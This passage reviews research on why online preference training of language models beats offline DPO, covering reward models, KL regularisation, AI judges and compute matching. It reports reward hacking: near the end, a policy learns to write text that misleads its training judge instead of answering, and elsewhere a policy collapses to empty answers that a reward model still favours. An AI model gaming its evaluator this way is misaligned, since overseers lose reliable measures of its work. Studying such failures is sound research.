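This equivalence does not contradict Song and colleagues' proof that RLHF needs weaker coverage than DPO, because they assume that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. This is realistic, since developers often clip or normalise rewards. They show that the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference model then cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 40. DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio with no such bound, so the two procedures search different sets of functions and the equivalence does not apply.

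*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also finds that RLHF performs comparably to offline DPO when the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions. In that case, RLHF could do worse than online DPO, because it trains its reward model without taking the current policy's outputs into account. In the paper's analysis, the method that learns the better reward produces the better policy, whether that reward is a separate model or implicit in the policy.

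### The same loss on old and new responses

Swamy and colleagues used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and OpenAI's summarisation data, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an SFT model on human-written summaries, then trained a DPO policy and a reward model from that checkpoint, each for one pass over the same 92,900 pairs.

For online DPO, the starting policy generated 25 summaries of each post in the preference data. The reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became the chosen and rejected responses of a new pair. Swamy and colleagues trained on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the same $\beta$, learning rate and number of gradient steps as in the offline run. GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries of 600 test posts with human-written summaries. The win rates below are averages over three seeds and come from the version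 submitted to ICLR.

| Win rate (%) | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

When training started from the SFT model, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger one. With 600 posts and three seeds, evaluation noise alone puts a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points on each difference, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. PPO's loss cannot be the cause, since neither run used it. The spread of the reward model's scores, which Razin and colleagues linked to slow policy-gradient training, cannot be the cause either, because the DPO loss uses only the label for which response won.

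Online DPO also improved the policy that offline DPO had already trained. With the smaller model, the added online stage led to a score 7.1 points higher than a second offline pass with the same number of gradient steps. The reward model had learned something from the human labels that the policy had not, although both had trained on them. The evidence from the larger model is weaker. The online stage added 4.5 points, but there was no second offline pass to compare it with, and the final score was slightly below that of online DPO started from the SFT model.

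A neglected baseline is unlikely to explain the gap, because Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO extensively and it scored well above earlier published results. The gain from online training also does not seem to come merely from exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments. To check this, they used a score that does not involve GPT-4o and combines the likelihood of the human preference data with a KL penalty. Online DPO after offline DPO improved that score too.

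### The best and worst of 25

Swamy and colleagues say that only the training data differed between offline and online DPO. But the responses differed in how they were selected as well as in where they came from. If the rewards of one post's summaries were normally distributed, the best and worst of 25 would be 3.9 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two picked at random, and the chosen summary would be about two standard deviations above the policy's average. Pan and colleagues had found that higher-quality chosen responses improve offline DPO too, so some of the gain could come from selection. The reward model is also more likely to rank two summaries correctly when they are this far apart than when they are close.

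Selection also takes compute. For one online run, the policy generated about 2.3 million summaries and the reward model scored them all, whereas offline DPO reused stored text. Matching the number of gradient steps does not remove this difference in compute.

For the online run, the starting policy wrote all 25 summaries of every post before training began. In that respect, the run resembles offline training on newly collected data, or one round of iterative DPO. Its advantage shows that a gain doesn't require continuous sampling from the updated policy, but the experiment can't measure how much such sampling would add.

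Sampling settings may also have helped the online run. Swamy and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.1, which makes a model pick its most likely next token almost every time, and evaluated at 0.01. Online DPO therefore trained on nearly the same kind of output that GPT-4o later judged, while the human preference data contained summaries from many other policies.

According to an appendix, Swamy and colleagues multiplied the logits (the raw scores for possible next tokens) by 10 before computing the probabilities in the loss for online DPO, but not offline DPO, to match the sampling temperature. A small change in the logits can then move the DPO margin about ten times as far, much as if $\beta$ had changed. So although both runs used $\beta = 0.05$, it may not have restrained the two policies equally.

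Pairing two of the 25 summaries at random, with the other settings unchanged, would measure the effect of selection, but Swamy and colleagues do not report such a run. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that selection alone is not enough. Their iterative DPO also used extreme pairs, but its average win rate after the first round was 41.2%, 22 points below offline DPO, and it did not overtake offline DPO until the third round. Each round typically covers a separate share of the prompts, here a third, so the policy from the first round had also trained on far fewer pairs.

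### More prompts and narrower data

Extra samples could make training easier even if they contain no new information. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku, which becomes easier when someone fills in more squares, although the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, they added the posts from the SFT data to the online run's prompts, nearly tripling its training set.

The win rate rose from 56.1 to 56.6 with the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 with the larger one, so more redundant samples of this kind hardly help. Xu and colleagues suggest that offline training involves a harder optimisation problem. This test can't show whether selection made that problem easier, because it varied only the number of posts and every pair still came from the best and worst of 25.

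A separate reward model might instead benefit more than a policy from varied preference data. Swamy and colleagues tested this by replacing the human preference data with a narrower set. The 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model wrote two summaries of each post, and GPT-4o picked the better one. The researchers then retrained the reward model and the policies on these pairs.

| Win rate (%), 1.4B | Human preference data | SFT model's summaries, GPT-4o labels |
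|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 65.2 |

Online DPO still added 8.4 points to the offline policy, so the reward model did not need varied data to be useful. However, this experiment had no two-pass offline run, and a second pass on the human data had added 2.5 points.

In the comparison from the SFT model, online DPO's lead fell from 6.4 points to 2.0 once the offline pairs also came from that model. Swamy and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since the reward model was then just relabelling the same policy's summaries. But it suggests that much of the original gap came from where the offline responses came from, which is close to Tang and colleagues' explanation. The new labels could also explain the smaller gap, because offline DPO learned directly from GPT-4o, which also judged the final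 summaries, while online DPO learned from a reward model trained to imitate GPT-4o's choices. Human labels on the same narrow set of summaries would separate the two explanations.

### Adding only a KL penalty

If online training wins because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model, fresh responses should help even without labels. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimises

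$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on stored preference pairs. It also samples new responses from the current policy and uses their log-ratios to estimate the KL penalty. It uses no reward model and no labels for the new responses, so any gain over DPO comes from regularisation rather than extra judgements.

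HyPO follows from the paper's coverage theorem. If DPO could discard every policy whose KL divergence exceeds $2R'/\beta$, it would have the same kind of guarantee as RLHF under partial coverage. Checking every policy is impossible, so HyPO replaces the hard limit with a KL penalty of adjustable strength $\lambda$.

Song and colleagues also trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation data, with three seeds for each result and GPT-4 as the judge.

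| | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.4B | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| HyPO, 1.4B | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| DPO, 2.8B | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| HyPO, 2.8B | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The penalty added 4.3 points to the smaller model's win rate and 6.1 to the larger one's, and cut the KL divergence by 40% and 29%, respectively. The smaller model's gain is less certain, because its win rates had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across seeds. Repeated training on the same pairs makes a model drift away from the reference model, and the penalty also slowed this drift when Song and colleagues trained for five passes.

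With Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model, the gains were smaller. The length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0 before training to 28.4 with DPO and 30.7 with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers in these runs.

On summarisation, HyPO's gains over DPO are about as large as online DPO's lead in the experiment by Swamy and colleagues, but regularisation may not explain all of that lead. Song and colleagues' offline DPO was much weaker than Swamy and colleagues', at 42.2% and 44.4%, though the judge also differed. Swamy and colleagues found that a low learning rate greatly improved DPO, perhaps because it limited drift, which would have left less for a KL penalty to correct. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that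 HyPO's win rate is below published PPO results on the same task. Regularisation therefore seems to account for part of PPO's lead, although the comparison with PPO relies on runs from another study.

Swamy and colleagues accept that regularisation contributes but argue that it can't fully explain the difference between online and offline training, partly because both kinds of run used the same regulariser. However, the regulariser was applied to different responses. Online pairs come from a policy close to the one being trained, so the regulariser can control that policy's behaviour better. Regularisation could therefore explain more of the difference than their argument suggests.

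### Separate and implicit reward models

Tajwar and colleagues had suggested that reward models generalize better than policies to responses unlike the training data. Swamy and colleagues found a difference between the two even on responses like the training data. They compared three ways of scoring a summary: the separate reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and an implicit reward trained without a reference model. The table shows the likelihood each assigned to the human labels on new pairs. A model that always gives both summaries equal probability would score 0.5.

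| Likelihood of the human labels | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Implicit reward, no reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

Likelihood depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A model that ranked every pair correctly but gave each correct label only a 52.6% probability would also score 0.526. Confidence doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. When Swamy and colleagues had each reward model pick from up to 25 summaries, the separate reward model made the best choices, followed by the implicit reward without a reference model and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same whether the SFT model or the DPO policy had written the summaries. Even DPO's own implicit reward could pick summaries that were better than the DPO policy's usual output, so the policy encoded somewhat more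 information about quality than its ordinary summaries showed.

The training settings may have contributed to the difference. The separate reward model had ten times the learning rate of the implicit ones and half their batch size, so it took twice as many steps in one pass. Swamy and colleagues had tuned DPO's settings for the quality of its summaries, not for judging pairs. But Zhang and colleagues used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size for both kinds of reward model, and the separate one was still better at matching the true preference probabilities and at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses.

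They also trained each kind on randomly flipped labels, which a model can fit only by memorising individual examples. The implicit reward model memorised them completely, while the separate one did no better than guessing. The two share most of the network, but the separate model's output layer has one weight for each hidden feature, while the implicit model's has one for each combination of feature and vocabulary item. So in practice, the two kinds of model don't seem to learn the same functions equally easily, even from the same checkpoint. If the implicit model can fit noise more easily, it may need more data to learn the real pattern.

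### Judging as the simpler task

Swamy and colleagues propose that the gap arises because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones, so 92,900 pairs may be enough to train a good judge but not enough to teach a policy directly. Training against that judge then produces a policy that is optimal for a simple reward function, so RLHF in effect searches only among such policies, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training on the preference data would give the same policy as RLHF if its search were restricted in the same way. They know of no practical way to do that except by fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it.

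The DPO derivation can convert a reward into a policy and back, so it may seem odd that one should be harder to learn than the other. The reason they give is that the conversion requires much more work in one direction. With $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, the optimal policy's logit for a token $a$ after the text $s$ is, up to a constant,

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y\ \text{continuing}\ (s,a)} e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

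Suppose a response has two tokens, and the responses AC, AD, BC and BD have rewards 2, 0, 1 and 1. The logit for starting with A is $\log(e^2 + e^0)$, about 2.13, and for B it is $\log(e + e)$, about 1.69. The best policy therefore starts with A 61% of the time. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy's first-token probabilities depend on the rewards of every possible ending. Summaries of up to 53 tokens have an enormous number of endings, and DPO has to learn these sums over endings directly from the pairs.

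Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and took the results as evidence that judging summaries is simple. Reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave nearly the same best-of-N results with both a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, although the larger policy wrote better summaries. If judging needed a large network, the larger reward models should have done better. But noisy human labels or too few preference pairs could also explain why all three performed alike. On more general prompts, the larger of Ivison and colleagues' reward models did give better best-of-16 results.

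Razin and colleagues dispute the related claim that an implicit reward model ranks answers poorly because it must also learn to generate good ones. They prove that it can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy becomes at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely to write a correct answer. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a policy that began with one correct answer in a million attempts would need to reach no more than about seven in a million. On the graph task, where finding a route is thought to be much harder than checking one, the implicit reward model was slightly more accurate than the separate one, which ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly.

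They instead blame the implicit model's reliance on exact words. In one test, they trained both kinds of reward model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, using a few fixed wordings. On paraphrases of those responses, the separate models were right every time and the implicit ones only about 2% of the time. This reliance would also explain why the separate reward model did better on new summaries, even if judging is no simpler than writing.

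The graph task shows that a task can be hard to generate for and easy to judge without making the separate reward model more accurate, so Swamy and colleagues' account of the likelihood results is incomplete. It doesn't refute their whole explanation, which is mainly about the quality of the policy. A model that recognises correct routes but can't produce one is an extreme case of judging well and generating poorly.

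If the advantage exists because a judge needs less data, it should disappear once there are enough labels to teach the policy directly. The earlier version of the study tested progressively smaller parts of the preference data and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues conclude that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close. The result is consistent with their explanation, but also with most others. The version submitted to ICLR omits this experiment, and its main comparison shows gaps of about 6 points.

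### Tasks where judging should be no easier

More specifically, the explanation predicts that online DPO should gain little when judging is as complex as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The first task was to summarise each post in two words. With so few tokens, the policy hardly has to plan ahead, so writing a summary should be almost as easy as judging one. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them, supplied the reference summaries for the test and judged the results on 6,000 posts. The SFT model won 6.3% of comparisons, offline DPO won 21.9%, and offline DPO followed by online DPO won 23.2%.

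The gain of 1.3 points is small even allowing for the lower win rates. It is 8% of what offline DPO added to the SFT model, compared with 41% on ordinary summaries. The prediction was therefore correct, but the task also changed other things. GPT-4o, a far stronger writer than the policy, wrote the offline pairs, so replacing them with the policy's own summaries may have lowered the quality of the chosen responses. Also, 25 two-word summaries sampled at temperature 0.1 probably include many duplicates, so the best and worst might be nearly the same, which would remove most of the benefit of selection.

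Swamy and colleagues made judging harder in the other task by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. The reward model was not given the reference. To predict the score exactly, it would have to infer the reference text for each post, and a model that could do that could also generate the text.

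| Training | ROUGE-L on new posts |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO, one pass | 0.354 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 0.352 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 0.358 |

Online DPO gave no improvement, while a second offline pass gave a slight one, so offline DPO had not reached its limit. This again matches the prediction. But the offline pairs in this task were already the best and worst of 25 summaries from the SFT model, so the online stage had no advantage in selection. Its responses also came from a policy only one training stage past the SFT model. If selection or the source of the responses caused the original gap, the gap should also disappear in this task.

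Other explanations also predict this result. Offline DPO used the true ROUGE-L ranking, while online DPO used a reward model's estimate of it, so no gain would be expected if online training needs an accurate reward model. An implicit reward's reliance on exact words would also do little harm under ROUGE-L, which rewards exact words. An experiment could separate these explanations from the claim about judging and writing by returning to ordinary summaries and building the offline pairs from the best and worst of 25, as ranked by GPT-4o. If online training still gave a gain, it could not be due to extreme pairs.

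## Online labelling by AI judges

A language model prompted to act as a judge can add information from its own training that the preference data lacks, which a reward model fitted to that data cannot do. When such a judge labels responses sampled from the policy during training, both the responses and the information in the labels are new, so either could explain a gain over offline DPO.

Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, studied pipelines in which one model writes the SFT examples and another labels the preference pairs. They attribute virtually all of the improvement from preference training to the labeller (such as GPT-4) being stronger than the model that wrote the examples (such as GPT-3.5). Plain SFT on examples written by GPT-4 did better than the existing pipelines.

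### The online AI feedback loop

The design comes from Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a prompt from the preference dataset and ignore its stored responses.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Ask the judge which is better, once in each order, and average the two results, because judges tend to favour a position.
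4. Update the policy with an ordinary offline loss, as if the pair had come from a dataset.

The responses and the label also depend on the policy's parameters, but the gradient does not include this dependence. By contrast, Xu and colleagues tested iterative DPO in which a learned reward model labelled whole batches between rounds.

Guo and colleagues used the DPO and IPO losses and a third, SLiC:

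$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \beta\big[\ell_\theta(x,y_c) - \ell_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

SLiC stops pushing the two responses apart once their margin reaches $1/\beta$. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models used in the experiments, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The offline runs used the original responses with human labels. Human raters then compared the results and graded each answer out of five.

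| Task and loss | Online better (%) | Tie (%) | Offline better (%) | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8 | 31.5 | 3.7 | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4 | 27.0 | 1.6 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 | 4.41 | 3.57 |

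The samples may have been small, since the percentages for DPO summaries, for example, match counts of 58, 26 and 7 out of 91. Even so, a split of 58 to 7 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%. RLAIF runs reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to an AI judge's labels. RLHF also trained on fresh responses, but a reward model fitted to the old pairs scored them, and it showed no visible gain over offline DPO, with an average quality of 3.38 against 3.46.

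### A smaller judge and a fixed reward model

Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation run with smaller judges. The table gives online DPO's win rate against four other policies, as judged by Gemini Pro.

| Training judge | Against SFT (%) | Against offline DPO (%) | Against RLAIF (%) | Against RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9 | 46.7 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
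| PaLM 2-L | 95.2 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 87.5 |

All three runs used fresh responses, but only the one with the largest judge beat offline DPO. With a judge the size of the policy, online DPO lost almost two times in three to offline DPO trained on human labels. Human raters saw less of a difference, 3.41 against 3.46. The judge size needed to beat offline DPO depends on the task or the policy. With PaLM 2-S as the policy and helpfulness as the task, even the XS judge was enough, with a win rate of 59.4%.

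Another run kept online DPO but took its labels from RLAIF's reward model. The resulting policy beat RLAIF but won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on the live judge's labels. Guo and colleagues think the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the responses used to train the reward model. A reward model that copied the judge badly from the start would also produce a weaker policy, and the run doesn't show which explanation is right.

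The result weakens the claim by Guo and colleagues that comparing online DPO with RLAIF isolates the learning procedure. They reason that the same model supplies the feedback in both, but in RLAIF that feedback passes through a reward model first, and this run suggests that the extra step substantially hurts performance.

A live judge's preferences are also easy to change. Asking it to prefer "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short" answers cut the average length on the helpfulness task from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, the last barely above the SFT model's 3.19. In early runs, the policy began adding the user's next turn to its own answers, including thanks for the help. Guo and colleagues stopped this by telling the judge to count such answers as unhelpful.

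### Four combinations of responses and labels

Separating the effect of fresh responses from that of new labels takes four training runs:

| | Original labeller | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | A: ordinary offline DPO | B: the same pairs, relabelled |
| Current policy's responses | C: the original raters label new responses | D: online AI feedback |

$C - A$ measures the effect of fresh responses with the labeller held fixed, and $B - A$ measures the effect of the labeller on the old responses. Their interaction, $D - B - C + A$, is probably positive, since fresh responses should help more when their labels are right.

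Guo and colleagues ran only A and D, so the large gap they found between them combines both effects and their interaction. Their judge-size test adds variants of D. B is cheap because it needs only new labels for stored text. Guo and colleagues found that a visible change in the policy took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples, so C is expensive with human labellers.

A simulated rater makes C practical. Tang and colleagues used one, and their offline runs belong in A. The fixed opponent in their evaluation was a C run, trained online with the gold model's labels. Their main online runs used a proxy model trained on the gold labels, so they don't belong exactly in either column. Zhang and colleagues ran A and close variants of B and D, but used a fitted preference model instead of a judge that has more information. Swamy and colleagues' offline run on GPT-4o labels changed both the responses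 and the labeller.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) revisited A and D on the same three tasks in *Direct Advantage Regression*, presumably using the datasets' human labels for the offline run. They also had an AI judge give numerical scores, which let them train with PPO and RLOO. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results, and each figure is an average over three seeds.

| Win rate against a reference, % (length in characters) | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
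|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2 (160) | 81.3 (275) | 77.9 (115) |
| Online DPO, AI preferences | 78.5 (207) | 89.8 (654) | 83.6 (45) |
| RLOO, AI scores | 80.2 (162) | 88.3 (379) | 84.6 (49) |
| PPO, AI scores | 65.9 (146) | 72.9 (185) | 82.2 (29) |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on all three tasks. PPO also used new responses scored by a judge during training, but it did worse than offline DPO on two of the tasks. RLOO did well with the same kind of scores, so PPO's weaker results are probably due to its loss or its tuning.

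### The same labeller for old and new responses

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares A with C, first in theory and then with a reward model as the rater. The theory assumes that every new pair is labelled according to the true preference probabilities. It also assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a simple policy whose scores are linear in fixed features of the response.

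Their argument concerns how coverage changes during training. A large enough first batch from the starting policy gives a rough estimate of the best policy. The updated policy then writes responses closer to those the best policy would write, so the next batch is more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Offline training keeps learning from the starting policy's responses. Up to constants and further logarithmic factors, the number of labelled pairs required is

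$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in the policy's parameters, $R$ limits how far apart the starting policy and the best policy can be, and $C$ measures how poor the coverage could be. Poor coverage and the demand for precision both increase the number of pairs needed. Their effects multiply in offline training but stay separate in on-policy training. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 1,000,000 pairs offline and about 46,000 on-policy. The formulas leave out constants that can be large, so only the growth rates are very informative. The offline figure is also a worst case. On-policy training still needs a first batch of roughly $C$ pairs, so a starting policy that almost never writes good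 answers remains a problem.

This theorem does not conflict with the data processing inequality, because an exact labeller supplies new information about the true preferences in every round. Kim and colleagues note that if the labeller is wrong, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead of the true ones.

The experiments used the same fixed reward model for on-policy and offline runs, so its errors affected both. In the on-policy runs, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained on Reddit summaries for five rounds. In each round it wrote two new responses per prompt, which were then labelled. The offline runs made five passes over the first round's pairs. Across five runs of each kind, scored by gpt-5-mini, the on-policy policy kept improving, while the offline policy levelled off early and then declined.

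The chat experiment started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM as the labeller.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0 | 31.4 | 52.5 | 75.9 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3 | 41.2 | 57.2 | 76.5 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 53.6 | 76.8 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 54.9 | 77.4 |
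| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4 | 43.5 | 55.5 | 77.3 |

Fresh responses added 4.2 points on the length-corrected score, although offline DPO still scored higher on TruthfulQA. When both kinds of run were trained on soft labels based on the reward model's score differences, the gap widened to 7.5 points. These results are good evidence that fresh responses help even when the labeller stays the same. They don't test the theorem's claim about sample numbers, because the on-policy summarisation run labelled five times as many pairs as the offline one.

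### Varying the judge on fixed responses

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) keeps the responses fixed and varies the labeller. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt before training, several labellers picked winners from the same pool, and DPO used their choices as training data. Two of the labellers were reward models. The others all used Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, which gave either one overall score, separate scores for four qualities, or scores on a list of yes/no requirements written for each prompt. For requirements that code could check, a program also contributed to the score.

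| Labeller | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, overall score | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge, four qualities | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| 72B judge, checklists | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

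Using a judge ten times the size of the policy made the policy worse on all four evaluation scores when the judge gave a single overall rating, though only slightly on Arena-Hard, but improved all four when the judge used checklists. Whether a prompted judge is better than a reward model therefore depends on the judge's prompt as well as the benchmark. The pairs were not quite identical across methods, because the reward models and the checklists each kept the 40% of pairs whose responses they scored furthest apart.

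An AI judge's accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. He and colleagues had ten language models label human-rated pairs, either by scoring each response or by choosing between the two. Scoring matched the human ratings more often than choosing did in all 28 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 405B on harmlessness, agreement was 60% with choosing and 82% with scoring.

A large general model isn't always the best labeller either. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter judge trained for the task each ran a knockout tournament among 16 of the policy's responses to every prompt. DPO on the trained judge's best and worst picks gave a better policy than DPO on GPT-4o's.

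### When the training judge's tastes affect the score

Online training optimises the policy for the judge's preferences, including any the judge shares with the model that scores the final policies. Offline DPO on human labels does not train on the judge's preferences. If the judge and the scoring model both favour long answers, for example, that preference would inflate the online policy's lead over DPO.

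The extreme case is one judge in both roles. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, ran online DPO with several labellers and had each one score the policy it had trained. They also tracked the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. These are their harmlessness results with randomly chosen pairs, averaged over three seeds:

| Training and scoring judge | Qwen3 1.7B, win rate (%) | Qwen3 1.7B, benchmark change | Gemma 2B, win rate (%) | Gemma 2B, benchmark change |
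|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 97.9 | −5.3 | 78.9 | −12.4 |
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 60.2 | 0.0 | 54.9 | −9.6 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 60.9 | +1.2 | 73.6 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | +0.5 | 68.5 | +0.3 |

The policy with the highest win rate in the table lost five points of benchmark accuracy. In one Gemma run with Beaver, the average answer was 206 characters long at the start, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver still gave the policy a win rate above 70%.

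Training with a stronger reward model can still lower benchmark accuracy. On UltraFeedback prompts, policies trained with Skywork, the stronger model, lost 9 to 10 points on average, while those trained with DeBERTa gained about one. The losses varied widely between seeds, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others were fine.

Guo and colleagues took several precautions against shared bias. They used Gemini Pro for automatic scoring instead of the model that judged responses during training. Both models agreed with human labels about 70% of the time, but both came from Google and may have shared some biases. Human raters provided a stronger check, though people often prefer longer answers too, and online DPO's were noticeably longer. So they also grouped the summaries by length, and online DPO had the highest human scores at a given length. Length is therefore unlikely to explain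 the whole lead, although each policy's summaries of a given length may come from different prompts.

In He and colleagues' results, online DPO's helpfulness answers were more than twice as long as offline DPO's, and its win rate of 89.8% is not adjusted for length. But RLOO came within 1.5 points of that win rate with answers little more than half as long as online DPO's. On harmlessness, the online answers were shorter than the offline ones and still won more often, so a correction for length would not account for every preference that judges share.

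Length correction can also raise or lower the measured gains. In the checklist study, it cut the AlpacaEval gain of the policy trained on Skywork's labels from 11.3 points to 5.3, but raised the gain of the policy trained with the judge that scored four qualities from 0.2 to 2.5.

Using a different judge can also fail. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. They then used GRPO to train policies against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, much as a reward model does, and others reasoned in writing first.

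Most policies trained with direct judges eventually earned the top score from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. A larger direct judge only delayed the fall. The gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have predicted this difference, because the 14-billion-parameter direct judge agreed with the gold judge slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did.

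Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy had learned to write text that misled the judge instead of answering the prompt. GPT-4.1 was not involved in the training and judged different prompts by a different method, but it still preferred this policy's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on creative writing.

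Human labels can also enter during training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a large set of AI labels with a small set of human ones. In one experiment, it simulates the AI labels by flipping 40% of the true labels at random. A shared bias toward longer responses is probably harder to correct, because random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs, while a consistent bias pushes the policy in the same direction each time.

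## Matching samples and compute

Online training nearly always uses more resources than offline training. An experimenter can match some of these resources across the two methods but rarely all of them, so the result depends partly on that choice.

### Five quantities to match

Two runs can use the same number of labelled pairs from annotators, take the same number of gradient steps (updates to the policy's weights), or generate the same number of responses. They can also use the same total computation, counting every network involved, or take the same wall-clock time, which depends partly on the hardware and how efficiently the software uses it.

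Suppose three runs start from the same 64,000 human-labelled pairs, and each takes 1,000 gradient steps with 64 pairs per step. The first trains on those pairs with offline DPO. The other two fit a reward model to them and use it to label new pairs. The second run generates two responses per prompt, while the third generates 25 and keeps the best and worst, as Swamy and colleagues did. Passing a response through a network once uses one unit of computation. Training the policy on a response uses three units, plus one for the reference model. Generating a response also uses one unit but takes ten times as long as processing stored text. These figures are invented and leave out the computation used to fit the reward model.

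| Invented runs | Offline DPO | Online DPO, 2 responses | Online DPO, best and worst of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs from people | 64,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Gradient steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Generated responses | 0 | 128,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Total computation (units) | 512,000 | 768,000 | 3,712,000 |
| Wall-clock time (hours) | 1 | 4 | 35 |

The two online runs use the same number of labelled pairs and gradient steps, but one generates 12.5 times as many responses as the other, uses nearly five times the computation and takes about nine times as long. Given as much computation as the run that used the most, offline DPO could take about seven times as many steps.

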